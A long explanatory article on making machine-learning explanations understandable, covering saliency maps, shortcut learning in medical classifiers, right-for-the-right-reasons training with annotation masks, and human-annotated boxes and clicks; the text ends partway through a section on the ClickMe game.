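# Using human feedback and human annotation to make model explanations easier to understand

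## What makes an explanation understandable, and what can people contribute?

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples. Developers give it many inputs with the right answers, such as chest X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and a training procedure adjusts numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels. In a small model, a person can read those numbers and see what each one does. Neural networks, which are behind most current image and language systems, contain millions of these numbers or more, and reading them doesn't explain why the model made a decision.

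An explanation is information that a person receives about why a model produced a particular output. Researchers in explainable AI have devised many methods for generating explanations and many for grading them. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic evaluation metrics. Even so, people often cannot follow the explanations they get, or find that these point to features no person would accept as a reason. People can help by marking the parts of an input that should matter, correcting the explanations they see, or taking tests on how well they follow them.

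### Heat maps, highlighted words and rationales

The most common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a score for its influence on the output. One source of scores is the input gradient, ∂ŷ/∂x_d, where ŷ is the probability that the model assigns to an answer and x_d is one input feature. A large value means that a small change in the feature would change the output a lot. Another source is LIME, which alters the input many times, records the model's outputs, fits a linear model to the results, and uses the linear model's weights as the scores. LIME works on any model, but *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) points out that repeating this procedure for a whole dataset at every training step can take too much computation. Gradients are much faster to compute, but they can be close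 to zero when an example is far from the model's boundary between answers.

For an image, the scores form a saliency map, a heat map drawn over the picture. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) built a network whose only task was to identify which hospital system had taken a chest X-ray. It correctly identified 99.95% of the test images from one of the hospitals. Their heat maps, which divided each image into 49 regions, showed that the corners, where technicians place a metal token before taking the picture, contributed especially strongly.

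The same kind of score can be used to colour the words in a text. Ross and colleagues trained a network to sort messages from two online discussion groups, one on atheism and one on Christianity, with 94% accuracy. In one message, "church" and "service" counted towards Christianity, as a reader would expect. But "13" also counted towards Christianity, and "edu" (probably left over from an e-mail address) counted towards atheism. Features like these are shortcuts, which predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the intended task.

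A rationale is the part of an input that a person marks, or a model selects, as the reason for a label. It is shorter to read than an attribution, which scores every part of the input, but it can hide how the selected parts fit together. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives a fact-checking example in which the most important words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". The claim is supported partly because "Rodney" occurs in both the claim and the evidence, but a list of separate words doesn't show that link.

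### A model that predicts well for a bad reason

The field's best-known cautionary case involves no image at all. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount a project from the mid-1990s that set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they scored 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature one weight. (The measure is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived; guessing scores 0.5.)

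The project also tried a method that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The data contained that pattern because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. A model that used the rule to decide admissions would have sent home patients whose good results depended on intensive care.

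The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew how to repair that error, for instance by removing the asthma feature, but they could not find the other errors of the same type, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients despite its lower accuracy. Ross and colleagues cite the case as a motivation for their own method, although they describe the predicted outcome as readmission to hospital, when it was death.

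More testing on similar patients would not have exposed the problem, because the test records contained the same pattern. Someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to supply the missing fact. In a 2022 slide deck, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under existing care. But he says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

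X-ray classifiers can go wrong in a similar way. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), the journal version of the hospital study, reports that 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The network may have used the hospital as a clue, which would fit this drop, but the researchers could not rule out other differences between the patient groups.

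### Plausibility, faithfulness and simulatability

People use "a good explanation" to refer to at least three properties. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people consider good reasons. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately it reflects what the model used. Simulatability is how well people can predict the model's output after seeing the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached that prediction. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already knew what the model had used would not need one. Researchers instead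 test the model by erasing the words with the highest importance scores and checking that the output changes, or by erasing those with the lowest scores and checking that it does not.

An explanation can be faithful to a model but implausible to people. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reported on networks that predicted COVID-19 from chest X-rays, whose saliency maps emphasised image corners and left-right markers as well as, or instead of, the lungs. The maps were useful because no radiologist would accept a corner marker as evidence of infection. They also fit the problem more closely than the heat map of Zech and colleagues, which explained a network that identified hospitals. That heat map shows how a marker can reveal the hospital, but not that their pneumonia network used the marker.

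Dembinsky and colleagues note, however, that when a map looks strange, the fault may lie in the model or in the method that produced the map, and a viewer cannot tell which. This is a reason to check the map by other means. The COVID-19 researchers also edited images by hand to pin down the shortcuts, according to Physics World in *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*.

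For the opposite case, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the highlighted content words and make better decisions, although none of the highlighted text influenced the model's output. Real systems may not offer even this benefit. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) found in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that a plausible map did not reliably show whether the decision beside it was correct.

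Measuring simulatability requires a test with people. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two forms of this test. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered version of that input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the counterfactual form to study explanations of language models.

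Both forms are easy to run badly. Some explanations include the model's predicted probability, which reveals the answer. And if the model is usually right, a participant can score well by solving the task and ignoring the model. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on different examples from the ones explained, measured each person's accuracy before and after they saw the explanations, and balanced the cases where the model was right against those where it was wrong. They also required an answer to every question, so explanations that applied to only a few inputs gained no advantage.

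Simulatability does not depend on plausibility. A doctor who learns that a COVID-19 detector responds to markers in the corners of images can use that to predict its output on the next image, even though the reason is absurd. The relation between simulatability and faithfulness is less settled. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness in which a person or a language model has to do the predicting. This view has some merit, but it is useful to keep the two terms separate because a perfectly accurate list of 50,000 pixel scores may not help a person predict anything.

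### Changing the explanation or changing the model

Changing the explanation method or the display can make an explanation easier to follow without changing the model. For example, Caruana and colleagues draw a graph even for asthma, which has only two values and needs only a single number. They reason that "up" for higher risk is quick to grasp and that some users are less comfortable with numbers. Showing five influential words instead of fifty is a similar change.

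The alternative is to change the model, so that there is something simpler or more familiar to explain. Caruana and colleagues did this as well. Their model has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted risk, g is a fixed function that converts it to a scale on which effects add up, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features that act together. A doctor can view every term as a line graph or heat map. On a dataset of 14,199 pneumonia patients, the model scored an AUC of 0.857, slightly above logistic regression (0.843) and the much less readable random forests (0.846). The model found the asthma pattern again, but this time an expert could set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk.

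The better graph only made the asthma error visible, whereas redrawing the term changed the model's predictions for patients with asthma. A model can also come to rely on more familiar features without becoming simpler. A network that relies on the lungs may be as complicated as one that relies on corner markers, but its heat map will make sense to a radiologist.

Many of the methods that use human annotation aim for this kind of familiarity. They add an explanation loss to the training objective, which penalises explanations that disagree with the annotation. Right-for-the-right-reasons training uses such a loss to teach a model to answer correctly without relying on features that people marked as irrelevant. Ross and colleagues explicitly assume that if explanations faithfully describe what the model does, constraining them should change what it does. If the explanations are not faithful,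 training may produce a nicer heat map without changing the model's behaviour. A readable design does not guarantee faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention weights, the internal scores a language model uses to combine words, which researchers had taken for explanations until later work cast doubt on them.

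### What people can supply

People can contribute before training by making annotation masks, which record which features should or should not matter for each example. Ross and colleagues use a table with one row per example and one column per feature, where a 1 means the feature should be irrelevant. Examples without a mask add nothing to the explanation loss. Human rationales instead mark what should matter, and training that uses them as well as labels is called explanation-guided learning. People who make masks at this stage have not yet seen the model's mistakes, so they may spend hours ruling out errors it would never have made.

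People make corrections after seeing an explanation. The doctor who redraws the asthma graph corrects the explanation directly. In each round of explanatory interactive learning, the model shows its prediction and explanation, a person corrects either one, and the developers retrain the model. People spend their effort on errors that have already appeared, but an unfaithful explanation will lead them to correct the wrong things.

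Ratings and preferences are easier for people to give, since they only have to say how good an explanation is or which of two they prefer. These judgments measure plausibility directly, but it is doubtful that they measure much else. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate how well explanations showed the model's reasons, and the ratings did not predict how much those explanations helped in counterfactual tests. A combination of four methods received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve participants' predictions.

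Finally, researchers can measure what people do with an explanation, such as how often they correctly predict the model's output or how long they take to respond. These measures don't depend on anyone's taste, though speed alone is weak evidence because a person can be quick and wrong. Good measurements also take a lot of work. Hase and Bansal collected more than 2,100 responses in person from 32 trained undergraduates, and the uncertainty around the effect of each method in text or tabular tasks was still roughly nine to thirteen percentage points either way. Response times are also less specific than masks, since developers can learn from a mask which feature to discourage but from a slow response only that something was hard.

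Whichever kind of human input a method uses, researchers need to test separately whether the model changed and whether people understand it better. To test the first, they can alter the feature that people ruled out, such as the marker in the corner of the X-ray, and see whether the output still changes. To test the second, they need to compare how well people predict the model's outputs with and without the new explanations. Both tests are necessary because a model can stop using the marker while its heat maps remain unclear to everyone who sees them.

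## How does right-for-the-right-reasons training work?

When two rules both give the right answer on every training example, the labels don't determine which one a model learns. For example, if every picture of a handwritten 3 has a patch of the same grey in one corner, a network could learn the shape of the digit or the shade of the patch, and both would score equally well in ordinary training. To favour the intended rule, Ross and colleagues penalize the model's sensitivity to features that a person has marked as irrelevant.

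### The mask and the loss

In the annotation mask A, an entry A_nd = 1 marks feature d as irrelevant to example n, and a 0 lets the model use it. Because each example has its own row, a mask can rule out the top-left corner of one picture and the bottom-right corner of another, which a single list of forbidden features for the whole dataset could not do.

Training then minimises a loss with three parts, which Ross and colleagues label "right answers", "right reasons" and "regular":

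L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ (right answers)

  + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² (right reasons)

  + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ² (regular)

Here n runs over the examples, k over the possible answers (the classes) and d over the features. The model gives class k the probability ŷₙₖ, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

The right-answers term is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. For each example, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class, so it is close to zero for a confident correct answer and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The regular term is the sum of the squares of the model's parameters θ. It discourages extreme parameter values and does not depend on the explanations.

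The right-reasons term is the explanation loss. For each example, the computer adds up the log probabilities of all the classes and calculates how fast that total changes with each feature. Multiplying by the mask sets this rate to zero for every feature that nobody marked. The computer then squares the remaining rates and adds them up, and λ₁ sets how heavily the result counts relative to the prediction error.

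People could instead mark the features that should matter, and the loss could increase the gradients on those features. Ross and colleagues decided against this because a confident model often has small gradients even on the features it should use. For example, slightly changing a clear image of a 3 still leaves a clear 3. Nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant feature should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant feature is zero.

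Later evidence supports the choice, at least for planted shortcuts. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) tested HINT, which rewards a model for attending to the right region. On small pictures of clothing with a misleading patch in the corner, HINT reached 58.2% accuracy, about the same as a network with no correction (58.3%). Rewarding attention to the clothing does not stop the network from also using the patch. But penalizing one bad reason can lead a model to rely on another, and Friedrich and colleagues recommend combining both kinds of feedback.

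Ross and colleagues penalise a model for using the marked features rather than deleting them, although deletion would be simpler. They prefer the penalty because human masks may be imprecise, and a penalised model can still use a wrongly marked feature if doing so helps it predict the labels well enough. The penalty also means they don't have to decide what should replace a deleted patch of an image.

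### An example with two features

In this example, a logistic regression has two features, each either 1 or −1. The first is a real indicator of the correct class. The second is a decoy that equals the first in every training example. The model computes a score, the logit, as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−logit). The table compares two sets of weights on the input (1, 1) and on (1, −1), where the decoy no longer matches the first feature.

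| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Logit at (1, 1) | Cross-entropy at (1, 1) | Squared gradient on the decoy at (1, 1) | Probability of the correct class at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 4 | 0.018 | 8.4 | 0.12 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.98 |

Cross-entropy is the same for both models, although one of them will fail as soon as the decoy changes. The regular term slightly favours that model, since 1² + 3² = 10 is less than 4² + 0² = 16. Only the right-reasons term favours the model that doesn't depend on the decoy.

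With two classes, the sum of the log probabilities is log p + log(1 − p), and its gradient with respect to the decoy is w₂(1 − 2p). For the weights (1, 3), p is 0.982, so the gradient is 3 × (−0.964) = −2.89 and its square is about 8.4. For the weights (4, 0), the gradient is zero for any p because w₂ is 0.

The example also helps explain why the formula contains logarithms. Ross and colleagues report only that penalising log probabilities worked best in practice, and that summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone. If the penalty used the gradient of p itself, the decoy's gradient would be w₂p(1 − p) = 0.053, or 0.0028 after squaring, about 3,000 times less than 8.4. A confident model could then rely on the decoy with little penalty. The log probability of the unlikely class still changes with the input when the model is nearly certain,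 which keeps the penalty large.

However, when p is exactly 0.5, the factor 1 − 2p is zero, so the penalty is zero even if the weight on the decoy is large. A model can therefore avoid the explanation loss by predicting 0.5 for every input.

### Choosing the weight of the penalty

Developers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on validation data, which are examples held back from training. This method is unreliable if the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, because a model that uses the shortcut will score well, and correcting the model may even lower its score.

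Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the right-answers and right-reasons terms are about the same size. In their test, accuracy was highest when the two terms were similar at the start of training, and it changed little when they differed by a factor of ten. When λ₁ was much too large, the prediction error hardly counted and the model did no better than guessing, as expected given that it can avoid the right-reasons penalty by predicting p = 0.5.

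"Right for the Right Reasons" uses λ₁ = 1,000 for most experiments. This is much larger than the 8.4 in the table because gradients are tiny before a model has learned anything. If the two-feature model starts with weights of (0.1, 0.1), its cross-entropy at (1, 1) is about 0.6 and its squared decoy gradient about 0.0001, so λ₁ would have to be roughly 6,000 to balance them. The right value depends on the data and the network, so developers can't carry it over from one project to the next. Balancing the two terms also doesn't confirm that the shortcut is gone, and developers still need some data without the shortcut to check.

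### The original experiments

In 2017, Ross and colleagues tested the loss on datasets where they had planted the shortcut. All the tests used a small network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units.

The researchers built Decoy MNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits on which the network scored 98% in training and 96% on new images. They added a 4 × 4 pixel grey square to a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the square's brightness was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so a 0 had a white square and a 9 had a nearly black one. In the test images, the brightness was random. The network now scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. When the researchers set the mask to 1 over the squares and trained again, test accuracy returned to the level of ordinary MNIST.

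Each of the 100 rows in the Iris-Cancer dataset joined 30 measurements of a breast tumour to four measurements of an iris flower, with one species of iris for each type of tumour. The network averaged 92% accuracy on test rows, but this fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from those rows. With a mask over the flower columns during training, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the test rows included the flowers. LIME identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement, so a person who relied on it to find the model's mistakes would not have known to correct the use of the flower measurements.

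The third dataset tested whether a mask could switch a model from one valid rule to another. It consisted of 5 × 5 pixel images in four colours. In one class, the four corners all had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours; in the other class, neither was true. Without a mask, the network consistently learned the corner rule. With a mask over the corners, it learned the top-row rule, and across a wide range of intermediate settings it used a mixture of the two.

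The switch took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the dataset. Only 50 were needed when the researchers included some in every batch, the small group of examples used in each training step. If 50 annotated examples are spread through a large dataset, most batches contain few or none, and little or nothing in those steps discourages the model from using the shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues later found something similar on Decoy MNIST, where a few dozen annotated examples were enough for this loss to overcome the patch.

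A good mask can also reduce the amount of labelled data a network needs. When Ross and colleagues penalised everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Penalising the corners had the opposite effect until there was enough data, possibly because the top-row rule is harder to learn.

These experiments show that the loss can work as intended. They provide much less evidence about human annotation, because the researchers knew exactly where each shortcut was and could fill in the masks without annotators. The shortcuts also occupied separate pixels or columns from the useful features. The two are seldom so cleanly separated in photographs and ordinary text, where results have been more mixed.

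### Finding other explanations when there is no mask

Sometimes nobody knows which features to rule out. For these cases, Ross and colleagues propose a procedure they call "find another explanation", which builds the masks from the models themselves:

1. Train a model with an empty mask.
2. Compute its input gradients on the training data and mark those that are at least a fraction c of the largest one. The researchers often set c to 0.67, which marked 2–5% of the gradient entries.
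3. Train a new model with these entries as the mask, so that it has to find different evidence.
4. Add the new model's largest gradients to the mask and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

After training, an expert looks at several accurate models and chooses the one with the best reasons. This takes less work than marking thousands of examples beforehand, but the expert still has to understand the explanations.

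On the colour images, the second model learned the top-row rule without help. The third, with both rules blocked, had noisy explanations and performed no better than chance. On Decoy MNIST, one extra round restored normal accuracy, but by the last round the networks were using the grey squares again in some cases. On the atheism and Christianity messages, the most influential words changed from round to round and stayed mostly sensible, but accuracy on new messages was unstable. An expert who chose the last model in the series could therefore get a worse one than an earlier round had produced.

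The original paper says that when the procedure stops, it has covered the space of possible models. Ross's master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), says only that it "may have" and gives a counterexample. One class lies in the top-right quarter of a graph and the other in the bottom-left, so either a vertical or a horizontal line can separate them perfectly. But the first network learns a diagonal line, which depends on both features everywhere, so the mask fills up at once and every later model faces the same penalty on all its features.

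His remedy is to train the models together. For each pair of models, the loss includes the squared cosine similarity of their input gradients, (v·w)² / ((v·v)(w·w)), where v and w are the two gradients. This term is 1 when the gradients point along the same line and 0 when they are perpendicular. When two networks were trained this way, one learned a vertical boundary and the other a horizontal one.

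A mask that covers every input makes the loss almost the same as double backpropagation, a 1992 method that penalises a network's sensitivity to every input to improve its accuracy on new data. Ross found that image networks trained this way had smoother input gradients that looked more sensible, though he makes no quantitative claim about them. In a pilot study, 11 people looked at digits that an algorithm had altered until a network misclassified them. They agreed with the network's new label for 16.4% of the images made to fool a penalised network and 2.0% of those made to fool an ordinary one. The penalised network's mistakes made more sense to the participants, but the study did not test whether people could predict them.

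### Penalties on other kinds of explanation

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that a mask over pixels is hard to write when individual pixels mean little to people. Later methods still add a weighted explanation loss to the prediction loss, but apply the penalty to a different explanation.

Grad-CAM produces a coarse heat map from a late layer of an image network, where each position summarises a sizeable region of the picture. It weights each of the layer's many feature maps by how strongly the answer depends on it, then adds them up. A penalty on this heat map discourages the network from relying on a whole region at once. The heat map must be enlarged to fit over the image, which blurs its edges. Grad-CAM works only for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters.

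Contextual decomposition splits the model's score for an answer into β, the part that comes from a chosen group of features, and γ, the rest. It carries this split forward through the network one layer at a time. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) penalises the absolute difference between β and a target chosen by a person. For a band-aid in a photograph of a skin lesion, the target would be zero.

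Because β can describe a group, a person can specify that pixels should matter together but not alone. Rieger and colleagues tested this on a version of MNIST in which each digit had its own colour in training and the colours were inverted in the test. An ordinary network scored 0.2%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned the colours. A single pixel can reveal a colour but not a shape, so the researchers penalised the contribution of single pixels, and accuracy rose to 31.0%. The input-gradient penalty, which acts on pixels separately, did not convey this instruction, and accuracy stayed at 0.2%. Even 31% is poor for digits, and the researchers point out that converting the images to a single colour channel would easily solve the problem.

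The target for a feature's importance can also be above zero. Using records of criminal defendants, Rieger and colleagues trained a model to give more importance to race and its interactions, so that it could learn how other features, such as age, relate to race. The share of Black defendants whom the model wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend fell from 47% to 39%, and the share of white defendants fell from 22% to 20%. When race was hidden from the model instead, the shares were 44% and 23%.

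Influence functions trace a prediction back to the training data. The usual version estimates how the model's parameters would change if one training example z counted slightly more. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the formula as

I(z) = −H⁻¹ ∇_θ ℓ(z, θ̂)

where ∇_θ ℓ(z, θ̂) is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the parameters, and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the training loss for every pair of parameters. A related version asks what happens if the example itself changes slightly, which makes it possible to score single pixels and apply a mask. The estimates are questionable as explanations of large networks. According to Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, they are poor at predicting what happens when someone removes an example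 and retrains the model, partly because an example's influence fades as training continues.

Friedrich and colleagues compared the four penalties on Decoy MNIST and Decoy Fashion-MNIST (the clothing images). The table gives average test accuracy over five runs.

| Explanation under the penalty | What the penalty reduces | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.9% | 58.3% |
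| Input gradient | sensitivity to each marked pixel | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| Grad-CAM | heat over the marked region | 97.4% | 78.6% |
| Contextual decomposition | contribution of the marked group | 97.1% | 76.7% |
| Influence function | influence of the marked pixels | 99.1% | 87.6% |
| None, images without patches | – | 98.8% | 89.1% |

The oldest and simplest penalty did as well as any of the others, probably because the patches are small and sharply bounded and share no pixels with the object. Rieger and colleagues got a similar result on Decoy MNIST, with 99.0% accuracy for input gradients and 97.2% for contextual decomposition.

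High accuracy can have causes other than the masks, so Friedrich and colleagues repeated the test with arbitrary masks, which should have had little effect. With input gradients, accuracy on Decoy MNIST rose by only 3.3 percentage points, compared with 19.9 for correct masks. With contextual decomposition, it rose by 17.8 points, almost as much as with correct masks (18.2), so most of the gain seems to have come from something other than the annotation. With influence functions, it fell by 22.1 points. On this evidence, the input-gradient loss made the best use of the annotations.

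Each penalty also improved its own kind of map the most. Friedrich and colleagues measured the share of each explanation that fell on the patch. On Decoy MNIST, the input-gradient penalty cut this share from 23.1% to zero in input-gradient maps, but only from 38.7% to 13.3% in Grad-CAM maps and from 59.8% to 32.1% in LIME maps. So a clean map of the kind used in training is weak evidence that the model has stopped using the shortcut.

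In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) propose applying the penalty inside the network instead of at the input. They give the example of a model that screens job applicants and should ignore gender. No fixed set of words in a résumé contains gender, so a mask over the input would be hard to draw. They look for a direction v inside the network that corresponds to the concept, for instance the difference between the average internal activity for inputs with and without it. They then penalise the average of ν(z, v)², where z is the network's internal activity on an input and ν measures how much the output depends on the concept. The network may still represent gender, as long as its score does not depend on it. People would supply examples of a concept, which may be easier than marking where it appears.

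### Why training through an explanation costs more

Ordinary training uses a forward pass through the network to get an output and a backward pass to find how the loss changes with each parameter. An input-gradient penalty requires another backward pass to produce the explanation. Because the explanation depends on the parameters, the computer must also differentiate through that pass, keeping its intermediate results in memory until it has done so.

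The two-feature example shows why the second differentiation is needed. At (1, 1) the penalty is w₂²(1 − 2p)². With weights of (1, 3), its derivative is about 6.2 for the decoy weight and 0.6 for the real one, so in a training step the penalty lowers the decoy weight about ten times as much. It also lowers the real weight slightly, because the penalty is smaller when the model is less confident, and the cross-entropy has to push that weight back up.

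The computer can do all this without writing out a full table of second derivatives, and summing over classes reduces the computation further. Penalising the gradient of each class separately would multiply the computation for the penalty by the number of classes, as *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) explains for penalties on network outputs. Ross and colleagues add up the log probabilities before differentiating, so they need only one extra gradient per example, however many classes there are. But the effects of different classes can then cancel out, as they do at p = 0.5.

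Rieger and colleagues measured training time and memory use on Decoy MNIST. One pass through the training data took 4.7 seconds without a penalty, 11.2 with the input-gradient penalty and 17.1 with contextual decomposition. Peak memory was 0.027, 0.046 and 0.068 gigabytes respectively. These figures seem to conflict with the paper's claim that contextual decomposition often needs far fewer computing resources than gradient methods. The claim makes more sense when developers start from a trained network and adjust only its last layers. Contextual decomposition produces its scores during the forward pass, so the computer needs no gradients for the frozen layers, whereas it must compute an input gradient back through every layer to the pixels. For their skin-cancer network, Rieger and colleagues could fit only 16 images per batch with the input-gradient penalty, and could not search widely for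 good settings. These limits may partly explain the penalty's weak result there.

More recent measurements are less discouraging. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (Nagano, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) applies an input-gradient penalty to images that a program has pasted together, so the pixels to mask are already known. With 32 images per batch, the penalty raised the time for one pass through the training data from 140 to 150 seconds and memory use from 10 to 14 gigabytes. But training needed only 15 passes instead of 50, which cut total training time from 1.9 hours to 0.6. The researchers had to calculate the loss at higher numerical precision to keep training stable.

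Training with even the slower of these gradient penalties takes far less time than training on LIME explanations would. On Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues measured 1.54 seconds per explanation for LIME and 0.000045 seconds for input gradients. At those speeds, one pass over 10,000 images would take more than four hours with LIME and about half a second with input gradients.

Among the penalties, influence functions require the most computation because their formula contains the inverse of the Hessian. The small network that Ross and colleagues used for Decoy MNIST has about 41,000 parameters, so its full Hessian would have around 1.7 billion entries. Practical methods use approximations, but Friedrich and colleagues still found that influence functions needed far more computing resources and slowed training. The researchers also had to cap the loss to keep the gradients from growing too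 large.

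## What happens when models are trained on regions or words that people marked?

People have to mark ordinary photographs, X-rays and texts themselves, because these don't come with ready-made masks as planted shortcuts do. They usually mark the parts that should matter, such as the bicycle in a street scene or the abusive words in a post. Developers must then turn those marks into a target for the model's explanation, and a badly chosen target can make the explanation worse.

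### From a box to a training target

A bounding box is a rectangle around an object. An outline follows the object's edge and takes much more work to draw. The computer turns either one into a grid with a 1 at every pixel inside the shape and a 0 everywhere else. If a photograph shows two bicycles, the grid for "bicycle" has 1s inside both boxes. Clicks or brush strokes mark the parts that a person finds most informative, and averaging them over several people gives a graded map instead of a grid of 1s and 0s.

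During training, an explanation loss compares this grid with the model's heat map for the same object. Comparing them pixel by pixel has a drawback, because a rectangle around a bicycle also contains a good deal of road and wall. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, the box covers 40 of them, and the bicycle covers 16. The table gives scores for four heat maps, each with a value of 1 on some pixels and 0 on the rest.

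| Hot pixels | Average difference from the box | Squared heat outside the box | Share of the heat inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bicycle (16) | 0.24 | 0 | 100% |
| The whole box (40) | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| The bicycle and 4 pixels outside the box | 0.28 | 4 | 80% |
| The whole image (100) | 0.60 | 60 | 40% |

The pixel-by-pixel difference is zero only for a map that fills the whole box, including the road and wall. A map of the bicycle alone scores 0.24, barely better than the 0.28 for a map that also includes pixels outside the box. The other two measures give the bicycle map the best possible score and let the model use any part of the box.

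Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared losses based on these measures on two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014. They proposed training on the share of the heat inside the box,

EPG = Σ M·A⁺ / Σ A⁺

where M is the grid, A⁺ is the positive part of the heat map and both sums run over all pixels. Their "Energy loss" is −EPG, so lowering the loss moves heat into the box. They also tested a version of the penalty from "Right for the Right Reasons" that acts on heat outside the box, and a loss that raises the heat inside the box but puts no limit on the heat outside. A map that covers the whole image would satisfy that last loss perfectly, and in practice it had only a minor effect on the heat maps.

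The Energy loss gave the best combination of EPG and F1. (F1 is an accuracy score that combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of objects that it detects.) The pixel-by-pixel loss did best on intersection over union, which divides the area that the heat map and the box share by the total area they cover. This is unsurprising, because a model scores higher on that measure when its heat map fills the box. Some of the VOC test photographs also have exact outlines, which let Rao and colleagues check what the models highlighted within each box. Models trained with the Energy loss put more of their heat on the object itself than models trained with the pixel-by-pixel loss, even though both were trained using only boxes.

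Since the Energy loss doesn't require the heat map to fill the box, the boxes can be loose. When the researchers enlarged them by 10%, 25% and 50% during training, results hardly changed with the Energy loss but got much worse with the pixel-by-pixel loss. Training also works with few boxes. On VOC, boxes on just 25 photographs, 1% of the training set, raised EPG by up to 23 percentage points while F1 fell by 0.3 points. With boxes on 10% of the photographs, the heat maps were about as good as with boxes on all of them.

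A B-cos network, whose design gives a faithful measure of each pixel's contribution, scored much higher than an ordinary network, with an EPG of 71.7% compared with 55.8% and an F1 of 79.4% compared with 69.0%. Training a B-cos network was 1.7 times as fast when the researchers applied guidance to a middle layer instead of to the pixels, and the pixel-level heat maps improved about as much.

As heat maps improved, predictions generally got worse, with F1 falling as EPG rose. Some networks improved on both measures, one of them by 7.2 points in EPG and 1.4 in F1. The general decline makes sense when people often appear with bicycles in both the training and test photographs. A person is then useful evidence that a bicycle is nearby, and a model that may use only the bicycle has a harder task. Boxes helped more when the pattern changed between training and testing. When waterbirds appeared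 only with water in training, boxes on 1% of the training images raised accuracy on images of waterbirds against land from 43.4% to 56.1%.

The study measured accuracy and agreement with the boxes. Rao and colleagues say well-localised heat maps are easier for users to understand, but did not test this with users.

### Clicks from an online game

A box shows where an object is, but not which parts of it people use to recognise it. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) collected that information through an online game called ClickMe. A player saw a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with the object's name above it. The player painted over the parts most informative for recognising the object, while a neural network attempted to classify a version of the picture that showed only the painted areas. The round ended when the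 network classified it correctly or after seven seconds. Faster rounds earned more points, and top scorers won gift cards.

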